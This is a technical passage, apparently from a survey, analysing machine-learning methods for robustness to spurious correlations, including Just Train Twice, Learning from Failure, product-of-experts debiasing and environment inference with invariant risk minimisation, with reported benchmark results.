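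Idrissi and colleagues compared Just Train Twice with a class-balancing baseline, which samples training examples so that the classes are equally common and uses no reference model. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for class balancing, 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for standard training. On CivilComments, class balancing (67.5%) and Just Train Twice (67.8%) were about level, and both were well above standard training (61.3%). On MultiNLI, whose classes are already equally common, all three scored between 67.5% and 68.0%.

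Just Train Twice has six settings to search, compared with four for the other two, so the equal budget may have held it back. Its CelebA result also varied a lot between runs (75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7). Still, this is the pattern one would expect if much of its benefit came from the rare class.

### Exchanging the errors for other images

Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set $E$ with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy went from 86.7% to 86%. This suggests that the choice of images within each group matters little, even if those in $E$ are the clearest cases of a misleading background.

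For waterbirds on land, the exchange could change very little, because 49 of the 56 were already in $E$ and any other selection of 49 would share at least 42 pictures with the original. The test is more informative for the other groups. Only about 13% of the waterbirds on water were in $E$, so most of the replacements were pictures that the reference model had classified correctly. These worked almost as well as the pictures it got wrong. So even if the reference model did pick out the pictures with mixed backgrounds, doing so helped the second model little.

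An appendix to the same paper seems at first to contradict this. When Liu and colleagues replaced the majority examples in $E$ with random majority examples, worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. They concluded that the particular examples might matter, though they allowed that the label balance could be responsible. I think the label balance is the more likely explanation. About 77% of the majority are landbirds on land, so a random draw would replace roughly 138 waterbirds on water with about 33 and fill the remaining places with landbirds on land. Replacing the minority examples with random minority examples changes the group mix much less, and accuracy fell only slightly.

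*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* offers similar evidence about a different family of methods, which retrain only the final layer of a trained network on held-out data. In its experiments, when the amount of data was fixed, the worst-group accuracy of these methods closely followed the ratio of minority to majority examples in the held-out data. Standard training on data with the same ratio reached a very similar accuracy.

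So in training the second model, $E$ works as a set of group weights. It determines roughly how much each group counts, and which examples it includes from each group hardly matters. The definition of a spurious feature also requires the members of $E$ to be the examples that the feature misled. That is true of less than half of $E$ on Waterbirds and almost none of it on CivilComments, yet the second model improved a great deal on both datasets.

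Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to repeat exactly the minority examples, which is what a perfect error set would contain. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below the 86.7% and 81.1% from the flawed error sets. On CelebA, this is because 98% of the minority examples are women without blond hair, so repeating them makes blond people even rarer. Repeating each group by its own factor works much better, but a single set of minority examples doesn't specify those factors. Worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the reference model found the minority.

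### Why a fixed error set does better than a moving one

The idea of training harder on difficult examples is older than Just Train Twice. *CVaR DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk) minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss:

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\qquad\text{where } 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i=1$$

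The weights $q_i$ that maximise the sum are nonzero only for the $\alpha n$ worst-fitted examples. The algorithm reselects the highest-loss examples at each training step. Like Just Train Twice, it uses no group labels, but its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments.

Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR DRO upweighted during training. On Waterbirds, with $\alpha=0.2$, the share of waterbirds on land among these examples varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% in $E$. At some points only 20% of the waterbirds on land were upweighted. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the upweighted examples than of $E$, but the best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, the smallest group's share of the training data, and a set that small included only 13% of the blond men.

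To test whether changing the set of upweighted examples during training was to blame, "Just Train Twice" also tried a version of its method in which $E$ changes. After a reference model trained for 50 passes, the second model replaced $E$ with its own current errors every $K$ passes, with all the settings tuned again for each $K$.

| Passes between updates of $E$ | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
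|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Updating $E$ frequently did much worse. A plausible reason is that the reference model's errors are informative only because that model relies on the background. Once the second model has trained on the repeated images, it relies on the background less, so its errors have other causes. Using those errors as the new $E$ removes the extra weight from the images that corrected the model. The model would then go back to relying on the background, which would produce the swings in CVaR DRO.

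The table doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since updating every 10 passes beat updating every 20, and updating every 50 did slightly better than the fixed set, which reached 86.7%. Liu and colleagues leave open why the fixed set matters. If the explanation is right, the improved model's errors pick out a different group, so the implied spurious feature changes even within one run.

### Its standing in recent comparisons

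Just Train Twice is now mostly used as a baseline. Jo and colleagues compared seven methods, including their own, that have group labels only for the validation set. Just Train Twice came last on Waterbirds (83.8%, against 86.3% to 90.9% for the others) and on CelebA (81.5%, against 82.0% to 90.4%). On CivilComments it came fifth, at 69.3%, within four points of the best. Garg and colleagues ranked it last of four such methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, but for those datasets they copied the 2021 figures instead of rerunning it.

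Several of the stronger methods train on the validation group labels, which Just Train Twice uses only to choose its settings, so the comparison is not quite even. For example, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, drop the reference model's guesses and retrain the last layer on half of the labelled validation data. They reached 90.9% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. Their table gives Just Train Twice 88.1% on CelebA, apparently a misprint for 81.1%, which makes the gap look much smaller than it is. They also object that Just Train Twice's first phase needs careful tuning to produce accurate groups. The experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest a slightly different problem, that the tuning finds a useful group mix whether or not the groups are accurate.

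Results on newer datasets are mixed. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.9% for Just Train Twice and 76.2% for group DRO. Garg and colleagues ran Just Train Twice on two datasets that Liu and colleagues had not used. The first consists of photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. The probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one was 0.892 for Just Train Twice and 0.957 for standard training. The second is a version of MNIST in which the model separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 after 95% of the eights have been removed. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% for Just Train Twice and 93.9% for standard training. The standard-training figures come from earlier papers, so differences in setup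 may explain a small gap like the one on MNIST, but they are less likely to explain the larger gap on skin lesions.

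## Learning from Failure and other models biased on purpose

The reference model in Just Train Twice is useful only within a window of training, which someone has to find. In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues avoid this search by changing the reference model's loss so that the model keeps relying, throughout training, on whatever it learned first.

### Two networks trained side by side

Learning from Failure trains a reference model $f_B$ and a final classifier $f_D$ at the same time. At each step it:

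1. draws a batch of training examples;
2. updates $f_B$ on the batch with a loss that favours examples it already predicts well;
3. gives each example a weight that depends on both networks' losses, and updates $f_D$ with the weighted loss.

The weights never affect $f_B$, so it stays biased even as $f_D$ improves, unlike the model that supplied the moving error set in Just Train Twice.

### Generalised cross-entropy

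Let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to an example's recorded label. The usual loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*, $-\log p$. The reference model instead uses *generalised cross-entropy*:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q=1$ it is $1-p$. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Nam and colleagues use $q=0.7$, so the multiplier is 0.93 for an example with $p=0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p=0.1$.

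The easy example may still have the smaller gradient, because cross-entropy pushes up the network's raw score for the recorded class in proportion to $1-p$, which is much larger for badly predicted examples. The next table shows how far the multiplier offsets this.

| $p$ | Push under cross-entropy | Multiplier $p^{0.7}$ | Push under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.093 |
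| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.039 |

Suppose the reference model gives one example's label a probability of 0.1 and another's 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the label's logit is nine times as large for the first example as for the second. Under the generalised loss, it is only about twice as large, and for an example at 0.01 it is less than half as large as for the one at 0.9. Examples that the reference model gets badly wrong therefore have little effect on its training.

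In ten-colour Colored MNIST, only the minority images penalise reliance on colour. As the network relies more on colour, their $p$ falls, which reduces their influence.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, originally designed this loss to keep a network from fitting wrong labels, which the network usually finds improbable. They kept $q$ below 1 because the loss at $q=1$ trains too slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the $q=1$ loss never exceeded 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the training data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Nam and colleagues took $q=0.7$ from this paper. The loss treats a mislabelled landbird and a genuine waterbird on land alike, which becomes a problem when the labels are noisy.

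### The weight on each example

The final classifier trains with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied for each example by a *relative difficulty* weight:

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the two networks on that example. Take two invented cases:

- A majority image shows a 3 in the colour that belongs to 3. The reference model gives the label a probability of 0.99 and the final classifier gives it 0.80. The losses are 0.010 and 0.223, so $W\approx0.04$.
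- A minority image shows a 3 in the colour that belongs to 7. The reference model gives the label 0.02 and the final classifier gives it 0.50. The losses are 3.91 and 0.69, so $W\approx0.85$.

The minority image gets about 20 times the weight of the majority one. If 1% of the images were like it, they would have about 17% of the total weight.

When the two networks have the same loss on an example, $W$ is one half. This is roughly the case at the start of training, when $f_D$ in effect gets standard training. The method has no cut-off between errors and correct predictions, and no factor like the $\lambda$ of Just Train Twice to tune. To keep the weights stable, Nam and colleagues compute them from a moving average of the losses.

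### Results

The table gives accuracy on balanced test images, in per cent. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 columns are for the version with weather effects and distortions.

| Majority share of training data | Colored MNIST: standard | Learning from Failure | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: standard | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 84.50 | 45.24 | 59.95 | 53.15 |
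| 98% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 76.30 | 30.21 | 49.43 | 40.19 |
| 99% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 71.33 | 22.72 | 41.37 | 32.11 |
| 99.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 59.67 | 17.93 | 31.66 | 29.26 |

Learning from Failure did better than group DRO in every row, although group DRO had the group labels. The tiny groups may explain some of the gap. When 99.5% of its images are in the majority, Colored MNIST has about 300 minority images spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour, or a little over three per group. Group DRO also optimises for the worst group, whereas these figures are averages.

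On CelebA, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on hair colour, averaged over the four groups, from 70.25% with standard training to 84.24%, close to the 85.43% of group DRO.

Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of photographs of six actions, each with a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water. Crowd workers sorted the photographs so that those with the typical place went into the training set and the others into the test set. Learning from Failure raised average accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%.

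This result is a little puzzling because, if the workers sorted correctly, the training set contains no minority examples for the method to upweight. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to a focus on relatively hard training examples. Perhaps the place is hard to make out in these photographs, but it isn't misleading in any of them.

### What happens with an ordinary reference model

To test how much the generalised loss contributes, Nam and colleagues trained the reference model with ordinary cross-entropy instead. On Colored MNIST with 99% majority images, accuracy fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than standard training (50.34%). On both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the method beat standard training by only about two points when the reference model used cross-entropy, compared with 19 and 21 points when it used the generalised loss.

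Premise 2 explains much of this. The ordinary network had partly learned the digit and classified about half of the minority images correctly, while the network trained with the generalised loss was close to random guessing on them. If the reference model can recognise the digit in many minority images, its loss on those images is low, so the method does not emphasise them.

The weight formula probably made matters worse. The two networks, trained with the same loss on the same images, would learn at a similar pace, so $W$ would stay near one half for almost every example. That would explain why the result was so close to standard training, even though a reference model that misses half of the minority should still help somewhat.

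The ordinary reference model in this ablation trained to the end, whereas Just Train Twice would have stopped it early. The ablation therefore shows that Learning from Failure needs some way to keep its reference model biased, but not that the generalised loss is better than early stopping.

How the final classifier uses the reference model also matters. Nam and colleagues replaced their weights with the rule of an earlier method, RUBi, which masks the classifier's predictions. Accuracy on Colored MNIST with 99.5% majority images was then 36.42%, about one point above standard training.

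Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested premise 2 more directly in *SelecMix* by measuring how well the reference model of Learning from Failure predicts the spurious attribute. On a synthetic benchmark, its accuracy was 77.44% when 0.5% of the training examples were minority examples and only 55.58% when 5% were. More minority examples push the reference model further towards learning the core feature, and the generalised loss only partly prevents this.

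In one set of face photographs, age is the label, gender is the spurious attribute, and 0.5% of the examples are in the minority. The reference model predicted gender with 51.07% accuracy, roughly the same as guessing. Learning from Failure still raised accuracy at predicting age from 56.20% to 65.60%. As with the error sets of Just Train Twice, a better final classifier is weak evidence that the reference model found the intended spurious feature.

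### A small network as the reference

Language researchers have biased reference models in other ways, mostly for the sentence pairs of MNLI. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) limits the reference model's size. The main model is BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters pretrained on a large amount of text, and the reference model is a two-layer version with about 4 million. Trained on the same MNLI data, the small model reaches 67% accuracy and the large one 84%.

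The method combines the main model with a frozen reference model through a *product of experts*. During training, it adds the two models' raw scores and computes the loss on the sum. It discards the reference model after training.

With two classes, let $w$ and $m$ be the two models' scores for the correct class. The push on $m$ is then $1-\sigma(w+m)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability. For an untrained main model with $m=0$, the push is:

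- 0.02 if the reference model is confidently right ($w=4$);
- 0.50 if it is undecided ($w=0$);
- 0.98 if it is confidently wrong ($w=-4$).

The main model therefore learns mostly from the reference model's confident errors. Sanh and colleagues checked premise 3 directly by reading 1,000 of these errors and sorting them by hand. In 43% of them, the reference model had answered "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had answered "follows" and the two sentences had at least five words in common. Earlier researchers had already identified both patterns as spurious features in MNLI. Sanh and colleagues also noticed a pattern they had not been looking for: words such as *dull* and *boring* often went with a prediction of "contradiction".

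The check doesn't measure how common these patterns are among the reference model's correct answers. It also covers only the 1,000 most confident errors, out of probably more than 100,000, and the rest may have other causes.

Results on HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, give further evidence for premise 1. The two sentences in each pair share many words, and the second follows from the first in half of the pairs. The small model was right on 99.80% of those pairs and 0.44% of the others, so it answered "follows" almost every time. Training the main model with the product of experts instead of standard training raised its accuracy from 26.74% to 56.41% on the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow. It lowered accuracy from 98.12% to 81.13% on the pairs where it does, and from 84.52% to 81.35% on MNLI.

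When Sanh and colleagues used a larger reference model, with 41.4 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. That was the best score on those pairs in the experiment, but it was misleading on its own, because the model scored only 3% on the pairs where the second sentence does follow and 28% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. The larger reference model had presumably learned much of the real task, so the product of experts discouraged correct reasoning, and the main model learned little more than to contradict the reference.

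This approach treats anything a small network can learn from the data as spurious, and that can include useful features. On SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, the product of experts lowered the main model's score from 88.68 to 83.11, and on a version with distracting sentences it raised the score only from 53.98 to 54.92. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned useful information that the main model should have kept.

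### A large network with little data

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, give the reference model the same architecture as the main model but train it on less data. For MNLI, they train a copy of BERT for three passes on 2,000 random examples. It then predicts the labels of the remaining training examples, which it can't have memorised because it hasn't seen them.

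The idea came from an experiment that added a code, usually matching the label, to 30% of the MNLI training pairs. Early in training, BERT was right on almost all test pairs with a matching code and wrong on almost all with a misleading one, but most of its predicted probabilities were only a little above chance. Training for several passes over a small sample produced the same reliance on simple patterns, with the much higher confidence that the later steps need.

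Utama and colleagues used two rules to choose the sample size and number of passes. The reference model should be right on about 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9. Neither rule requires group labels, whereas Just Train Twice needs them to choose its stopping time.

With a product of experts, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly above the 67.9% of a version designed to target word overlap. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. Another variant, which lowers the main model's confidence on examples that are easy for the reference model, improved accuracy on all four other inference datasets tested, by about one point on average. The equivalent variant that targeted word overlap did worse than standard training on two of the four.

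They also trained ten reference models on different random samples. One failed to learn anything. The other nine consistently scored 79–85% on the examples that a simple word-overlap model gets right and 56–59% on those it gets wrong. The gap supports premise 1. However, a model that relied only on word overlap would get nearly all of the second kind wrong, so these reference models had clearly learned something else too. Utama and colleagues interpret this as the models relying on several biases at once, but some of it could be a real grasp of the task.

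This method implicitly defines a spurious feature as whatever a pretrained network can learn from a couple of thousand examples, so the definition depends on the pretraining. A stronger pretrained model might learn the task properly from 2,000 examples, and we could then infer little about spurious features from its errors. The rule of 60% to 70% accuracy offers some protection, since such a model would score too high.

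### Examples that a network forgets

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) track a network's predictions throughout training, checking them after each of five passes over the data. They call an example *forgettable* if the network classifies it correctly at one point and wrongly later, or never gets it right. They then train BERT for three passes on the full data and three more on only the forgettable examples, with a smaller learning rate.

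They compared forgettable examples from three networks on MNLI. The simplest averages the word vectors in each sentence, so it ignores word order. The second, a BiLSTM, reads the words in sequence, and the third is BERT itself.

| Source of the extra training examples | Number of examples | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard BERT) | – | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Random choice | 63,390 | 84.3% | 63.6% |
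| Forgotten by BERT | 17,748 | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Forgotten by the BiLSTM | 46,740 | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgotten by the word-average model | 63,390 | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The random choice rules out extra training alone as the cause of the gain. Weaker networks also gave slightly better sets than BERT, although the size of the set changes with the network.

The forgettable examples are a mixture, far from a pure minority group. In the full MNLI data, 31.5% of the contradictions contain one of a few negation words, compared with 10.4% of the other pairs. Among the examples that the word-average model forgets, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. The correlation almost vanishes in this set, which makes it useful for training, but the negation words are not misleading in most of its examples. Word overlap shows a similar pattern, except that the usual correlation is slightly reversed.

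Under forgetting alone, a feature counts as spurious if examples that fit it are easy to learn and stay learned. An example can fail that test for many reasons, including a wrong label or a difficult sentence. The word-average model adds a second condition, that the feature can't depend on word order. "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" are identical to that model, so it can't learn the difference in meaning however long it trains. This helps premise 2 hold, provided that the core feature depends on word order. If the core feature were the choice of words, the same model would learn it, and the method would treat it as spurious.

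### Later ways to amplify a bias

For images, the method ReBias also builds the bias into the architecture. Its reference model uses only small patches of an image, which suits spurious features such as colour and texture. Hwang and colleagues compared methods on datasets with 99.5% majority examples. On Colored MNIST, ReBias scored 71.42% and Learning from Failure 63.86%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, ReBias scored 22.13%, slightly below standard training at 23.26%, while Learning from Failure scored 29.36%. The built-in assumption about what is spurious therefore helped on Colored MNIST, where it was right, but not on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it was wrong.

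SelecMix, by Hwang and colleagues, again treats the features that networks learn first as spurious. Its reference model turns each image into a list of numbers instead of predicting a label, and its loss pulls images with the same label together. A factor $p^q$, like the one in generalised cross-entropy, gives more weight to pairs that are already close, so images with the same colour tend to end up near each other.

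The method then looks for pairs that contradict this arrangement: two images with the same label that are far apart, or two with different labels that are close together. It blends the two images, giving more weight to the one it selected as the partner, and gives the blend the partner's label. The partner is likely to be a minority example, so this adds minority examples where there were few. On the face photographs, accuracy was 71.60%, up from 65.60% for Learning from Failure. The new reference model also predicted gender somewhat better, at 59.13%.

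Here a spurious feature is whatever makes the network represent images similarly early in training. Hwang and colleagues point out that their benchmarks are built so that the features learned early are spurious, and that it is unclear how to tell in advance whether this holds for a given dataset. If the network learned the shape of the bird first, the method would select birds of the same class with different shapes and birds of different classes with similar shapes. Blending them would weaken the link between shape and label, and could leave the final classifier more dependent on the background than standard training would.

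## Environment inference: splitting the data where a reference model misleads

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure use a reference model to decide how much each training example should count. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, instead uses one to sort the examples into environments, then trains the final model to rely only on patterns that hold in all of them. It builds on earlier work in which the environments came with the data.

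### The invariance condition and the IRM penalty

An environment might be the country where someone took a photograph or the hospital that recorded a scan. The motivating example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Cows may stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries, but the shape of a cow indicates a cow in both. A model that used only stable patterns would therefore use the shape.

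Let $\Phi(x)$ be the model's *representation* of an input $x$, meaning whatever the model extracts from $x$ to base its prediction on. The representation satisfies the *invariance condition* if, for every value $h$ that it can take and every pair of environments $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]$$

With two classes, 0 and 1, this expectation is the fraction of examples with representation $h$ that belong to class 1. Examples with the same representation should therefore have the same mix of labels in every environment.

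In two-class Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other, so a representation that encodes only colour violates the invariance condition. The digit predicts the label equally well in both, so a representation that encodes only the digit satisfies the condition. A constant representation also satisfies it if each class is equally common in both environments, but is useless for prediction. The training objective therefore has to reward accuracy as well as invariance.

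Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does this by looking for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Solving that problem exactly is expensive, because each candidate representation requires a separate optimisation in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

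Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ is a multiplier on the network's output, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in that environment would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down, which shows whether the network is too confident there or not confident enough.

Suppose a network uses only colour and gives a probability of 0.85 to the class that usually goes with that colour. It is overconfident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident in the other. The gradients are $+0.087$ and $-0.087$ respectively, and no single level of confidence would make both zero. A network that uses only the digit and gives the digit's class a probability of 0.75 has a gradient of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

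IRM's main theorem covers only linear relationships and needs more environments as the problem grows, although two were enough on Colored MNIST. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method with equal care and reported that neither IRM nor other invariant methods consistently beat standard training across a set of image tasks.

### The three steps of EIIL

Someone usually has to supply the environments, and often nobody has recorded them. EIIL replaces the missing record with a reference model, in three steps:

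1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ with standard training and freeze it.
2. Find the split of the training data into two environments for which the IRM penalty on $\tilde\Phi$ is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on that split with an invariant learner, such as IRM.

In the second step, each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The loss for an environment then becomes a weighted sum over all $N$ examples,

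$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i),$$

and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent to increase the penalty. These soft assignments make the search tractable, since a search over all ways to divide 50,000 images in two would be hopeless. At the end, the algorithm draws an environment for each example at random according to its probability.

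The search uses only the reference model's outputs, which are computed once, so it takes little compute even for large networks. On Waterbirds, EIIL took 4.737 hours, compared with 4.716 for group DRO alone. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the split and updating the final model, and saw no benefit.

### The best split for a reference that uses only colour

Proposition 1 of the same paper describes the ideal case, in which the reference model uses only the spurious feature. The split that most violates the invariance condition then puts the examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label (the majority) in one environment and those where it disagrees (the minority) in the other. Conversely, if the environments are already the majority and the minority, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature violates the condition as much as any classifier can.

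Take 100 red images from Colored MNIST, 85 from class 1 and 15 from class 0. A colour-only reference model gives each of them a 0.85 probability of class 1. The table compares three ways to split them. The last column gives the sum of the squared gradients over the two environments, calculated for a reference model that gives green images a 0.15 probability of class 1.

| Split | Class 1 in environment A | Class 1 in environment B | Difference | IRM penalty |
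|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | about 85% | about 85% | about 0 | about 0 |
| The environments supplied with the dataset | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Agreement against disagreement | 85 of 85 | 0 of 15 | 1 | 2.24 |

A difference of 1 is the largest possible, so the environments that came with the dataset are far from the most informative ones. Training with IRM on the inferred split pushes a model much more strongly to drop colour.

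The split helps only if the core feature predicts the label equally well on both sides. This holds in Colored MNIST because labels and colours are flipped independently, so the digit matches the label in 75% of the images whether or not the colour is misleading. In Waterbirds, waterbirds make up 23% of both the majority and the minority, so the class balance doesn't change either. Other datasets may not meet this condition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* warns that splitting data on an arbitrary variable can produce diverse environments but destroy the invariance being sought.

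### One confidence bin and the error split

Creager and colleagues also describe a simpler search. It puts examples with nearly the same reference model output into the same bin, then divides each bin by label. The 100 red images form one bin. The 85 of class 1 go to one environment and the 15 of class 0 to the other.

The reference model predicts class 1 for the whole bin, so it is correct on the 85 images and wrong on the 15. It predicts class 0 for the bin of green images, so there it is correct on the images of class 0. If the correctly predicted images from both bins go into one environment and the errors into the other, the second environment is exactly the error set $E$ of Just Train Twice.

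However, the rule could also send class 1 to the first environment in both bins, which would produce one environment per class. The binned measure doesn't distinguish this split from the split by errors, because it compares labels only within a bin. The split by class is much less useful, since no representation can satisfy the invariance condition when every example in an environment has the same label. The gradient penalty, which adds up the two bins before squaring, does distinguish the splits. It is 2.24 for the split by errors and zero for the split by class, where the contributions of the 85 correct predictions and the 15 errors cancel.

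In practice, the binned search split the data by the reference model's errors. On Colored MNIST the model was so confident that only two bins contained images. The binned version reached 69.0% test accuracy, and the gradient version 68.4%. Creager and colleagues point out that their first stage is then equivalent to the first stage of Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues developed independently at about the same time.

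### What the second training stage adds

Given the same split, Just Train Twice only reweights the errors by a fixed $\lambda$. On Colored MNIST, the best single predictor of the label in the reweighted data depends on $\lambda$. The digit predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images at any $\lambda$. Colour does better if $\lambda$ is below about 2. If $\lambda$ is above 17, the opposite of the colour does better, because images with misleading colours dominate the reweighted data.

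Learning from Failure appears to have gone wrong in this second way. When Creager and colleagues ran it on the two-class dataset with its default settings, its accuracy was 15.0% on the training data and 90.0% on the test data. Label noise limits a classifier that relies on digit shape to 75%, so the network must have learned to predict the opposite of the class each colour usually goes with in training, which is usually correct in the test data.

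Unlike reweighting, IRM requires the same prediction to be equally reliable in both environments. Predictions based on colour or its opposite fail this requirement at any weighting. An experiment on census records shows how much the requirement adds. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the training data, 94% of the men and 6% of the women do, and in the test data the figures are reversed. Standard training scored 31.1% on the test data and EIIL scored 78.8%.

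In a separate set of runs, Creager and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM on randomly chosen environments | 94.7% | 17.6% |
| EIIL without the IRM penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| EIIL | 68.7% | 79.8% |

Without the penalty, EIIL gives the two environments equal total weight. If the environments are the errors and the correct predictions, this is Just Train Twice with $\lambda$ set to the ratio of their sizes. Most of the gain on these records therefore comes from finding the split and reweighting it, and the penalty adds about ten points. Each method was tuned with up to 20 random settings on the test data, so all the accuracies are biased upward. The penalty also needs tuning, since the results varied with how many training steps used it.

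On Waterbirds and CivilComments, EIIL's second stage was group DRO over the two inferred environments, without an IRM penalty. This makes EIIL even closer to Just Train Twice. The main difference is that group DRO adjusts the weight of the errors during training, whereas Just Train Twice keeps its weight $\lambda$ fixed.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group test accuracy for the other two datasets, in per cent.

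| Dataset | Standard training | EIIL | With environments or groups supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (two-class) | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (group DRO) |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (group DRO) |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the dataset's own environments, as the comparison of splits would suggest. The gap is 2.9 points and the standard deviations over ten runs are 2.7 and 2.3, so the difference may not be reliable. A network trained on greyscale copies of the images, which can't use colour, reached 72.6%.

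On Waterbirds, the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land mostly fell into the same inferred environment, which is direct evidence for premise 1. The reference model trained for one pass over the data, and training it for longer gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network relies mainly on the background early in training. Just Train Twice needed far more passes, but its learning rate was very small, so the two reference models may have been at a similar stage of training.

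The CivilComments result is much weaker evidence than it looks. Creager and colleagues tuned the reference model along with the rest of the method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. The selected model gave every comment the same answer, so it had learned nothing about the identities the comments mention. Its errors were all the comments in one class, which made the two environments the toxic and the non-toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 5.4 points, to about the level that Idrissi and colleagues reached with plain class balancing (67.5%).

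### Varying the label noise

Colored MNIST also allows a controlled test of premise 1, because the experimenter can change the share of flipped labels. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images regardless of this share, but the digit becomes more reliable as fewer labels are flipped. The two are equally predictive when 15% of the labels are flipped.

Creager and colleagues repeated the whole procedure at a range of noise levels, with a newly trained reference model each time:

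- Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the supplied environments.
- Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than standard training.
- Below 10%, standard training did well and EIIL failed.

They then replaced the trained reference with a hand-coded one that predicts from the colour alone, and EIIL did well at every noise level. The search for a split and the invariant training therefore work at low noise too. The trained reference fails there because it learns the digit, which is a better predictor than the colour.

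The failure follows from the invariance condition. If the reference model predicts from the digit, its errors are the images with flipped labels, so one inferred environment contains the correctly labelled images and the other contains the wrongly labelled ones. For ideal reference models, the next table gives the percentage of images in which each feature predicts the recorded label.

| Reference model | Environment | Digit | Colour |
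|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour (25% noise) | Correct predictions | 75 | 100 |
| Uses colour (25% noise) | Errors | 75 | 0 |
| Uses digit (5% noise) | Correct predictions | 100 | 85 |
| Uses digit (5% noise) | Errors | 0 | 85 |

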